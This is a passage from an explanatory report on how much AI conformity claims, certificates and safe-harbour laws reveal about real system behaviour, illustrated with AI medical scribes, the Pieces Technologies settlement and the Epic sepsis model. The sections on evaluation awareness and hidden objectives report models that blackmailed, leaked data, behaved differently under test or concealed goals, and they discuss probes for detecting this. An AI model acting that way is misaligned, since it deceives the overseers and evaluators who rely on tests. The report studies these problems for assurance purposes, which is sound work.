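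In 2016, staff of the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described a similar pattern in data security. They found that the lapses the agency had alleged in its cases corresponded well with the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which predates its AI framework. In its case against the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to monitor its network for malicious software from an earlier intrusion. Intruders broke in three times in 21 months and compromised more than 619,000 payment card numbers. A company that followed the framework's advice on responding to incidents would presumably have looked for that software.

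These accounts make the causal explanation plausible, but they come from people who study organisations after something has gone wrong. They do not show how many organisations had the same gaps but no incident, or had good procedures and failed anyway.

### Selection and causation

A certificate could also predict good behaviour without improving any product. Careful vendors already have most of the records an auditor will ask for, so certification costs them less and they are more likely to apply.

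In an invented example, 100 vendors sell AI scribes. The scribes from the 50 careful vendors name the wrong drug in 2 of every 1,000 notes, while those from the 50 careless vendors do so in 12. Forty careful vendors and ten careless ones obtain a certificate without changing their scribes. The average error rate is then 4 per 1,000 notes among certified vendors and 10 per 1,000 among the rest. A clinic that chooses a certified vendor will see fewer of these errors on average, even though certification has not prevented any.

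This selection effect is good enough for a clinic choosing between vendors today, but it is no use to a government or large hospital network deciding whether to make certificates compulsory. If all 100 vendors had to get certified but changed nothing, the average rate would be 7 in 1,000, the same as before. The certificate would also stop helping clinics tell careful vendors from careless ones. A requirement reduces errors only if certification causes vendors to improve their systems, as it did for the vendor that added the check against the medication list.

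Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because vendors with poor reputations may have the most to gain from certification. Researchers have measured such adverse selection in older certification schemes. It could hide a real benefit. If certification led the worst vendors to cut their rate from 12 in 1,000 to 8, their scribes might still be worse than those of vendors that never applied. The before-and-after comparison that Lane sketched for AI standards would help to separate the effect of certification from that of selection. Choosing at random which vendors get help with certification would separate them better.

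### What a certificate is worth as evidence

A clinic that only wants a prediction can combine selection and causation in one number, the likelihood ratio. This is how much more often adequate scribes come with a certificate than inadequate ones do. "Adequate" needs a definition, for example that the scribe names the wrong drug in fewer than one note in 1,000. The clinic starts with its prior odds, which are the odds it would give that the scribe is adequate before hearing about the certificate. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior odds, which are the odds afterwards:

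posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of all scribes are adequate, and that 80 percent of the adequate ones and 60 percent of the inadequate ones come with a certificate. All figures in this example are invented. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Out of 200 scribes, 80 adequate and 60 inadequate ones would have a certificate, so seeing one raises the clinic's confidence that a scribe is adequate from 50 percent to 57 percent (80 out of 140).

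Suppose that 90 percent of adequate scribes and 10 percent of inadequate ones pass a test. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass raises the clinic's confidence that a scribe is adequate from 50 percent to 90 percent.

| What the clinic learns | Share of adequate scribes | Share of inadequate scribes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe has a certificate | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
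| The scribe has no certificate | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The scribe passed the test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| The scribe failed the test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

The test is more informative mainly because so few inadequate scribes pass it. If every adequate scribe had a certificate and the share of inadequate ones with a certificate stayed at 60 percent, a certificate would still raise the clinic's confidence that a scribe is adequate to only 62.5 percent. If the certifier instead certified only 10 percent of inadequate scribes, a certificate would raise that confidence to 89 percent. A certifier that wants its certificates to be informative should therefore concentrate on refusing inadequate scribes, which it cannot do reliably if the standard lets each vendor choose its own limit. In this example, a missing certificate also changes the clinic's confidence more than a certificate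 does, so a buyer might use certificates to screen out vendors and rely on other evidence to choose among the rest.

A second certificate may add very little. If an attestation of alignment with the NIST framework had the same likelihood ratio as the ISO certificate and were fully independent of it, the two together would raise the clinic's confidence to 64 percent. If both rest on the same paperwork, confidence stays close to 57 percent. Confidence also depends on the prior. If only one scribe in ten is adequate, the clinic can be only 50 percent confident in a scribe even after it passes the good test.

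Published statistics often give only half of a likelihood ratio. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a report in which 68 percent of organisations that had suffered a breach had no AI governance policy, and calls this the report's most consequential finding. Whether it is evidence that policies prevent breaches depends on the share of organisations without a breach that also had no policy. If that share was also 68 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the figure is no evidence. If it was 34 percent, the ratio is 2, which is some evidence, although the difference could still come from the kind of organisation that writes a policy rather than from the policy itself.

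### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a classic explanation of why many companies keep up procedures that do little for their products. They argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and programmes partly because the people around them expect it. An organisation with the expected structures looks legitimate and attracts money and support more easily, whether or not the structures improve its work.

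General rules often get in the way of particular tasks, however, so organisations let their daily work diverge from the rules. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Goals become vague, managers leave the daily work to professionals, and inspection becomes ceremonial. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", they wrote, adding that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI scribe vendor would fit this description if it reported how many risk assessments it had completed but had never counted how often its scribe recorded the wrong drug.

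Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. Staff commit themselves to the official procedures and then work out informally how to get things done, and this good faith may bring out their best efforts. A vendor with ceremonial paperwork can therefore still have a good scribe. In their theory, accreditors, boards and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because close inspection would imply that somebody might not be competent or honest. A clinic does the same when it files a vendor's certificate without asking for test results.

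The theory also suggests that decoupling should be weaker when buyers can easily evaluate what an organisation produces. In that case, Meyer and Rowan expected a market to develop in which customers gain the right to inspect and efficiency often decides who succeeds. Reliable counts of how often a scribe records the wrong drug would make scribes much easier to evaluate, and vendors would then gain less from paperwork alone.

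The 1977 paper supports its argument with examples but does not measure how common decoupling is. In a later study, *Faking it or muddling through* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen examined 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under the same pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. A gap between a vendor's policy and its practice is therefore weak evidence that the vendor meant to deceive anyone.

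*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling that matter for audits. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its policy. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the goal. Suppose a scribe vendor's policy is to test each release on 200 recorded visits. If the engineers skip the test when they are short of time, that is policy–practice decoupling. If they always run it, but the recordings are of actors reading slowly from a script in a quiet room, that is means–ends decoupling, because the scribe could pass every time and still confuse drug names in a noisy clinic.

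An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may well catch the skipped test. The same auditor could approve the useless test for years, because its records would be complete. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is the more prevalent and more consequential form, at a time when organisations face growing pressure to follow their own policies. They expect it to make organisations more complex, keep them constantly reforming and often divert resources from their core goals. For a vendor, this could mean a larger compliance team, a new AI policy every year and fewer engineers working on drug names.

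Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers have to move from asking whether companies carry out such activities to asking how the activities affect the environment and society. For AI frameworks, this would mean asking how much the scribe's error rate fell after the vendor adopted one.

### The stress test of the NIST framework

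The simulation by Simons and Broniatowski, in which GPT-5.5 played staff at a lender, shows one way people could use the NIST framework sincerely and still change nothing. A language model graded the 120 responses, with instructions not to reward polish, length or fluency in the framework's vocabulary. It judged whether the proposed work had "governance value", meaning that the work improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide on or correct a problem. It also judged whether the work would plausibly make a harm less likely or less serious, which required a concrete mechanism.

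All 120 got full marks for turning the framework into suitable tasks, but only 57 got a clear yes for governance value and 22 for plausible risk reduction.

Responses written from more senior roles had governance value more often. All 30 responses as a senior executive did, compared with 18 of 30 as a business-line executive, 6 of 30 as a middle manager and 3 of 30 as a system owner. Simons and Broniatowski's explanation is that the people closest to a system often see the problem first but cannot pause the system or pay for a correction. They do not conclude that executives reason better.

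Responses about the model that scores loan applications also plausibly reduced risk more often (17 of 60) than responses about the language-model assistant (5 of 60). In one scenario, staff had come to rely too much on the assistant. None of the 20 responses to it got a clear yes for risk reduction, although the simulated staff could see what was happening. The scenario resembles one in which clinicians have stopped reading their scribe's notes.

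The study included no real employees, covered only consumer lending, and used a scoring method that nobody had validated. Some of the results also follow largely from how the scoring worked. The rubric treated risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value, so risk reduction would not be expected to appear without governance value, and it never did. The rubric also rewarded a connection to authority, which executives have by definition. However, the simulated staff knew unusually well who in the organisation could decide what, and Simons and Broniatowski reasonably suspect that real employees would know this less well. They propose trying the method on people next.

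The easiest parts of adopting a framework, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are often the most visible. Slowing down a deployment or restricting how staff use a system is harder and gets less notice. Legislators can reduce or worsen this imbalance through what they choose to reward.

### When the law rewards conformity

According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. Texas and Colorado wrote NIST's documents into safe harbours, which are legal rules that give a party full protection, or part of a defence, if it followed a named framework.

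Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers itself through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a company that relies on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, so the rule is narrower than many summaries suggest.

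Law firms describe the role of the NIST profile in the act differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents compliance with the profile as a separate safe harbour. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition that applies when a company discovers a violation through a risk review, which fits the wording of the act better. On that reading, compliance with the profile does not protect a company that never noticed its violation, and a company that finds its violation by testing is protected without following any framework.

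The defence also has little bearing on ordinary mistakes. Most of the act's prohibitions concern intent, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A scribe that names the wrong drug by accident violates none of them. The attorney general, who enforces the act, may ask a company for "any metrics" it uses to evaluate its system's performance, but a company that has never measured anything would have none to provide. Even so, the act encourages conformity claims. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* includes advice to align with the NIST framework and "be ready to show regulators you've done your due diligence". A company that follows this advice will want records that persuade a regulator, which may not be the ones that help its engineers.

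Colorado gave the NIST framework more weight in its original AI Act, which the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed to protect consumers from discrimination by algorithms. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for important decisions had to take "reasonable care", and could demonstrate it with a risk programme consistent with the framework. The act also contained an affirmative defence, which the accused company had to prove. As well as being otherwise in compliance with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an acceptable alternative, the company had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review.

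Nobody found out how well this worked, because the act never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, about two months before the act was due to start. On May 14, the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the new law's starting date, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

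Colorado's new act gives companies no defence for following a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also drops the duties the old defence covered, which were to take reasonable care and run a risk programme. The Colorado General Assembly instead requires developers to tell their customers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, and lets consumers ask for a human review of a decision that goes against them. The act also states that compliance with it is no defence under any other law. It focuses more on the product than the old safe harbour did, but it does not require developers to disclose a failure rate. Developers only have to disclose the limitations they know about, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose.

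Both safe harbours assumed that a court could decide whether a company complies with a NIST framework. Companies often asked the FTC whether complying with the Cybersecurity Framework would satisfy the agency. But in their 2016 statement, the FTC staff answered that "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because it contains no specific requirements and each organisation uses it to set its own goals. They still recommended it, partly because it gives technical staff and executives a common language. In an enforcement case, however, the FTC would consider whether the company's security was reasonable, given the sensitivity of its data, its size and the cost of better tools. The same reasoning applies to the AI framework, which NIST also says is not a checklist.

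### When a vague claim becomes deceptive

Even if there is no such thing as complying with a framework, a claim to be aligned with one can be deceptive, as can a statement that is literally true. The FTC acts against deceptive business practices, and its long-standing test is whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase.

The claim "informed by NIST principles" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false. "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is false if nobody ever compared the company's practices with the document, and "NIST-certified" is false for any AI product. True statements are harder to judge when they suggest more than they state. Suppose a vendor advertises its scribe as "safe and accurate, aligned with the NIST AI RMF" but has never counted the scribe's errors. A clinic could reasonably take this to mean that the vendor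 has evidence of accuracy. A vague claim of alignment seems most likely to be deceptive in a case like this, because of what the vendor implies about the product.

Regulators can usually challenge a number more easily than a claim that a system "aligns" with a framework. The Texas attorney general's action against Pieces Technologies, for example, was based on advertised accuracy figures. Vendors therefore have a reason to stay vague. A vendor that publishes a failure rate of 12 in 1,000 risks someone showing that the rate is really 20, a risk that a competitor avoids by only mentioning NIST.

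Safe harbours could correct some of this. A company that looks for faults in its own system creates records that others can use against it in court, so its lawyers may prefer a less thorough search. Protecting companies that find and fix their own violations removes that deterrent. Safe harbours also give smaller companies a definite task when legislators cannot set a failure limit for every use of AI. A law that refers to the latest version of a framework can keep up with the technology without a new bill each year.

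Careless companies may acquire the paperwork too. The claim would then become more common among inadequate systems, and its likelihood ratio would fall towards 1. How far it falls depends on what a company has to do to earn protection. Almost any vendor can write a policy or hire a consultant to map its documents to NIST's subcategories. It is much harder for a vendor to show that it tested 1,000 notes and found the wrong drug in 12, that it told its customers, and that it found only three such errors when it repeated the test after the repair.

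## How behaviour is measured and how far the measurement can be trusted

If a vendor reports that its software put the wrong drug in 12 of 1,000 notes, that number depends on how the vendor chose to measure errors. Other choices could have produced 5 or 30 from the same software, so a buyer needs to know which ones the vendor made.

### From recordings to a failure rate

The vendor first has to define the failure precisely enough that two people reading the same note would usually agree on whether it occurred. "Names the wrong drug" leaves unclear whether a missing drug counts, and whether errors are counted before or after the clinician corrects the draft. The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per drug name or per note. If a scribe gets one drug name in 200 wrong and the average note contains four drug names, about one note in 50 contains an error. A vendor would probably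 rather advertise the lower, per-name rate.

The test cases should resemble the visits in which the clinic will use the scribe. A random sample of the clinic's own recordings represents common visits well but includes too few rare ones to measure the scribe's error rate on them precisely. If 5 percent of visits involve an interpreter, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50. Even if the scribe gets all 50 right, its true error rate in such visits could be nearly 6 percent. The tester can include more of these visits and then give each one less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

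The tester then runs the exact version the clinic will use, with the same language model, settings, note template and microphones. Language models can produce different notes from the same recording, so it helps to run some recordings several times. Two reviewers compare each note with its recording, ideally without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. A careful tester also plants known errors in some notes to see how many the reviewers catch.

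The tester reports the resulting failure rate with its range, which for 12 in 1,000 was roughly 0.7 to 2.1 percent.

The tester has to repeat all this after an update, and small samples often fail to show that a scribe has got worse. If an update doubled the error rate from 1.2 to 2.4 percent, comparing 1,000 notes from each version would detect the change only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,900 notes from each. Running the same recordings through both versions usually reduces the number of notes needed, because differences between the visits then matter less.

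### What a clean test can show

A vendor may test its scribe and find no wrong drugs, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If each note independently has a chance p of containing a wrong drug, the chance that a test of n notes finds none is (1 − p)^n.

A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which the clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest rate that remains is the one at which

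(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers check n notes and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 notes without an error, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100. After 3,000, it could be almost 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, a vendor needs about 300,000 consecutive notes without an error, or about 474,000 notes if reviewers find one. At ten minutes a note, checking 300,000 notes would take 25 people a year.

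### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries in seven months with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent, which it guaranteed by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The announcement also cited the company's "commitment to the NIST framework", so hospitals received a conformity claim and a failure rate together.

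Later that year the company's figure was a hundred times lower, at "under 0.001%", or 1 in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*. Pieces may have improved its software or changed what it counted as severe. The lower figure may also be a notation error, since the August announcement gives the rate in one place as "<.001", which is 0.1 percent as a fraction but could easily be mistaken for 0.001 percent.

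About 3,000 clean summaries would support the first figure, and about 300,000 would support the second. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries for either, but a summary counts as evidence only if somebody has checked it against the patient's record. The August announcement does not give the number checked.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. According to his office's press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. His investigation found that the advertised metrics, including the rate of less than 1 in 100,000, were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them. The press release does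 not include a corrected rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. According to its reply in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the agreement does not mention the products' safety and concerns only how the company reported hallucination rates under a severity-based classification. The agreement imposes no financial penalty and expires after five years, and the attorney general can rescind it after one year if asked. Pieces also noted that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in such summaries. The lack of a common system is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also makes the advertised rate less useful, because a hospital cannot check or compare a rate of "severe" errors unless it knows what the vendor counts as severe.

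Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A severe hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 severe hallucinations among them, and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 5,400.

Even 300,000 checked summaries might not have been enough, because reviewers make mistakes. If they catch only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports an upper limit of 1 in 50,000 on the rate of such errors. If they also wrongly flag one good summary in 1,000, they will raise about 100 false flags in 100,000 summaries that contain a single real error, so somebody has to recheck every flag before counting the errors. Clinicians' edits are an even weaker measure, because a busy clinician who overlooks an error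 does not edit it. The August announcement quotes a hospital executive who was reassured by how few edits clinicians had made.

The bound also assumes independent cases. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient, and software that misreads a patient's allergy once may well misread it again. In the extreme case, where all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, 300,000 summaries amount to only about 21,600 independent cases. A run with no errors would then support a limit of about 1 in 7,200. The correct limit probably lies between this one and the one that assumes independence, and a vendor can estimate it by measuring how often errors recur in the same patient's summaries.

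### The Epic sepsis model

Even a well-supported failure rate describes only the setting where it was measured. The best-known example in health care involves software that is simpler than AI scribes and predates them. In 2018 Epic, a leading maker of hospital record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that staff need to treat early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

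Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 across three sites. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested the model on records from the university's own hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019, and about 7 percent of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 33 percent of the hospitalisations with sepsis and raised no alert in 83 percent of those without it. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, it would flag about 22 of 66 sepsis cases and raise almost 160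 false alarms.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

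Later studies suggest that location also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). One of the studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Vendor figures do not always fall this much in outside studies. Epic reported an AUC of 0.80 for a different model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and outside studies found an average of 0.79. However, results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the average would have been a poor guide for some hospitals.

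Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. The new version did better than the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Outside criticism may have contributed to the improvement, since the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

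The improved model still needs local validation. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. Alerts were not always more reliable where the AUC was higher. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so false alarms made up a larger share of its alerts.

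Wong and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the unit of counting. At Michigan, the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases when they counted whole hospital stays, and 13 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. When they counted each 15-minute score and looked for sepsis within the next four hours, the figures fell to 25 percent and 2 percent. The study did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths, which would require comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model.

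A scribe's accuracy may depend just as much on the site, since accents, background noise, specialties and commonly prescribed drugs all vary between clinics. A vendor's rate from other sites is a reasonable starting estimate, and checking a few hundred local notes can show whether it is badly wrong.

### Construct validity

The dispute over billing codes was about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model can predict billing codes well and still be poor at finding patients who need antibiotics. Similarly, a scribe's language model could do very well on medical exam questions and still transcribe drug names incorrectly.

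*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 general safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. It found that 81 percent test only for risks that the designers knew about and specified in advance, and that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Most report a single figure without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they separate the levels.

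Many benchmarks also measure a stand-in for harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 95 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. The refusal rates are similar, but estimated exposure per query is about six times higher for hate or toxicity, partly because such requests are more common in real conversations. The method is rough because it assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. A clinic could similarly give more weight to drugs it prescribes every day than to those it prescribes once a year.

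Benchmarks usually need automated graders because there are too many answers for people to read, but these graders introduce errors. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five test suites on 26 small language models. On most of the suites, a grader gave each response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Under this rule, a model that refuses half of the dangerous requests and fully complies with the rest scores 0.5, the same as a model that answers every request with gibberish, so a buyer cannot tell them apart by this score alone.

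Ambiguous grades were so common that the models' safety rankings changed substantially depending on how the researchers treated those grades. Larger models write more fluently and may cause fewer ambiguous grades. The study had no human grades for comparison, so it shows that the rankings are unstable but not which one is right. Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking for separate figures for the shares of safe, harmful and ambiguous responses.

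### Systems that recognise a test

Even a test with the right cases, definition and graders can mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several leading developers faced a conflict between their goals and their instructions or circumstances. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked data, and models also distinguished between test and deployment settings.

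Adding test cases does not correct for a system that behaves better when it recognises a test. For example, a system might recognise 90 percent of test cases and fail in 1 of 1,000 of those, but in 20 of 1,000 of the rest. A very large test would give a precise estimate of about 3 failures in 1,000. In daily use, where the system rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 20 in 1,000, and the confidence interval would not reflect the difference.

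An AI scribe that only turns speech into notes is unlikely to behave this way, though it can still perform better in tests than in use if the vendor's test recordings are unusually clean. The concern is greater for AI agents that pursue goals over many steps. For both, a tester can draw cases from real use, remove signs that they are tests, and compare the results with outputs that reviewers sample after deployment. If the system fails noticeably more often in use, the failure rate from the test can't safely support a claim. This check works for failures that are visible in the output, but it may miss a model that behaves well in both settings and would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose.

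### Hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that an advanced model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. Behavioural tests record only outputs, so they cannot distinguish a model that conceals such a goal throughout testing from one that never had it. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

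The paper's proposed remedy depends on how much access evaluators have, which it rates on a five-level scale. Behavioural access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. "Outside-the-box" access adds documentation, "grey-box" access comes closer to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and "white-box" access opens up its internal workings. The highest level is "state-embedded". For seven laws and policies, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, the paper compares the access needed for the required evidence with the access independent evaluators usually get. In all seven, the usual access was not enough for at least one claim. The paper acknowledges that these ratings involve judgement, but reports that the overall result holds under other plausible ratings.

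The paper explicitly limits its argument to claims with very serious consequences. It concedes that behavioural assurance "is often adequate" for narrower properties, such as demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and bounds on narrow capabilities. The wrong-drug rate is one of these narrower properties, because the error appears in the output and a reviewer with the recording can find it.

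If a model conceals a hidden goal perfectly, behavioural tests provide no evidence about whether the goal exists, because a clean record is equally likely with and without it (a likelihood ratio of 1). If concealment is imperfect and each test has a 5 percent chance of exposing the goal, 60 independent tests would all miss it less than 5 percent of the time, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that the goal is absent. But if one in ten models with a hidden goal conceals it perfectly, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many tests the evaluator runs. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common perfect concealment is, which the tests cannot measure.

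Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its internal activity. They cite a study in which probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. At that rate, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90 percent of the flags would be false alarms. Researchers also have to train and check probes on examples of deception they already recognise, so a probe might not work on a new kind. In another experiment they cite, teams that had both the data and tools for examining a model's internals were better at finding a hidden objective than a team that had neither, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tools from that of the data. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

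### Claims that behavioural evidence can support

Behavioural evidence is strongest for claims about how often a visible failure occurs in a named version and setting, when the claimed rate is high enough to check with a practical number of tests. One confirmed case shows that a failure can happen. The rarer a failure is claimed to be, the more tests it takes to support the claim, and sampling cannot show that a failure never happens.

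| Claim | Behavioural evidence that would support it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe can confuse two drug names | One confirmed case | Gives no frequency |
| It names the wrong drug in fewer than 1 in 100 notes at this clinic | About 300 independent notes without an error, or a larger sample with few errors | Applies to the version and kinds of visit tested |
| It is about as accurate in visits with an interpreter as in others | Large enough samples of both kinds of visit | A random sample may contain too few visits with an interpreter |
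| It makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes | About 300,000 independent notes without a severe error | Cost, reviewers' mistakes and repeated errors |
| A model has no hidden objective | Tests can reveal one but cannot rule it out | The model may conceal it |

When a harm must be very rare, a clinic can sometimes measure two more frequent failures that must both occur to cause it, instead of measuring the harm directly. If the scribe names the wrong drug in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes, and a pharmacist misses fewer than 1 in 100 such errors, fewer than 1 note in 100,000 should lead to the wrong prescription. Finding no wrong drug in about 3,000 notes would roughly support the first rate, and a pharmacist catching all of 300 planted errors would roughly support the second. But the calculation assumes that the pharmacist catches the scribe's real errors as reliably as the planted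 ones. The real errors may be harder to catch, because drug names that the scribe confuses by sound may also look alike to the pharmacist.

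## What the evidence on AI systems shows

A clinic that counts the wrong drugs recorded by its scribe learns only about that scribe. To learn whether vendors that claim conformity tend to have lower counts, somebody would have to record the claims of many vendors, test all their scribes in the same way and compare the claims with the results. In 2023 NIST promised an evaluation that might have done this, but it does not appear to have published it.

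Other evidence is less direct. Researchers have compared companies' promises and certificates with what the companies disclose, and a testing firm has compared how AI models behave. Neither comparison relates conformity to behaviour across vendors, so neither shows whether a certified vendor's product is likely to be better than an uncertified one's.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect the models' weights from theft, and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. Like a claim of alignment with the NIST framework, the commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

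Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero.

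All 16 companies had made the commitments, so knowing that a company had signed would not have helped a buyer distinguish OpenAI from Apple. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would have been a better guide, since its six members had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, which may partly be because they had more time to publish something than companies like Apple, which had five months.

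The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is hard to interpret. A company that scores zero for protecting its model weights may have poor security, or good security that it sensibly keeps secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some commitments do not suit companies that largely do not develop models.

It is just as hard to infer a system's behaviour from a high score. One indicator is whether a company reports safety evaluations. A company that published a failure rate of 1 in 50 would seem to satisfy it as well as one that published a rate of 1 in 5,000. The study also cannot show whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months to clarify this.

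### Certificates and safety tests for AI agents

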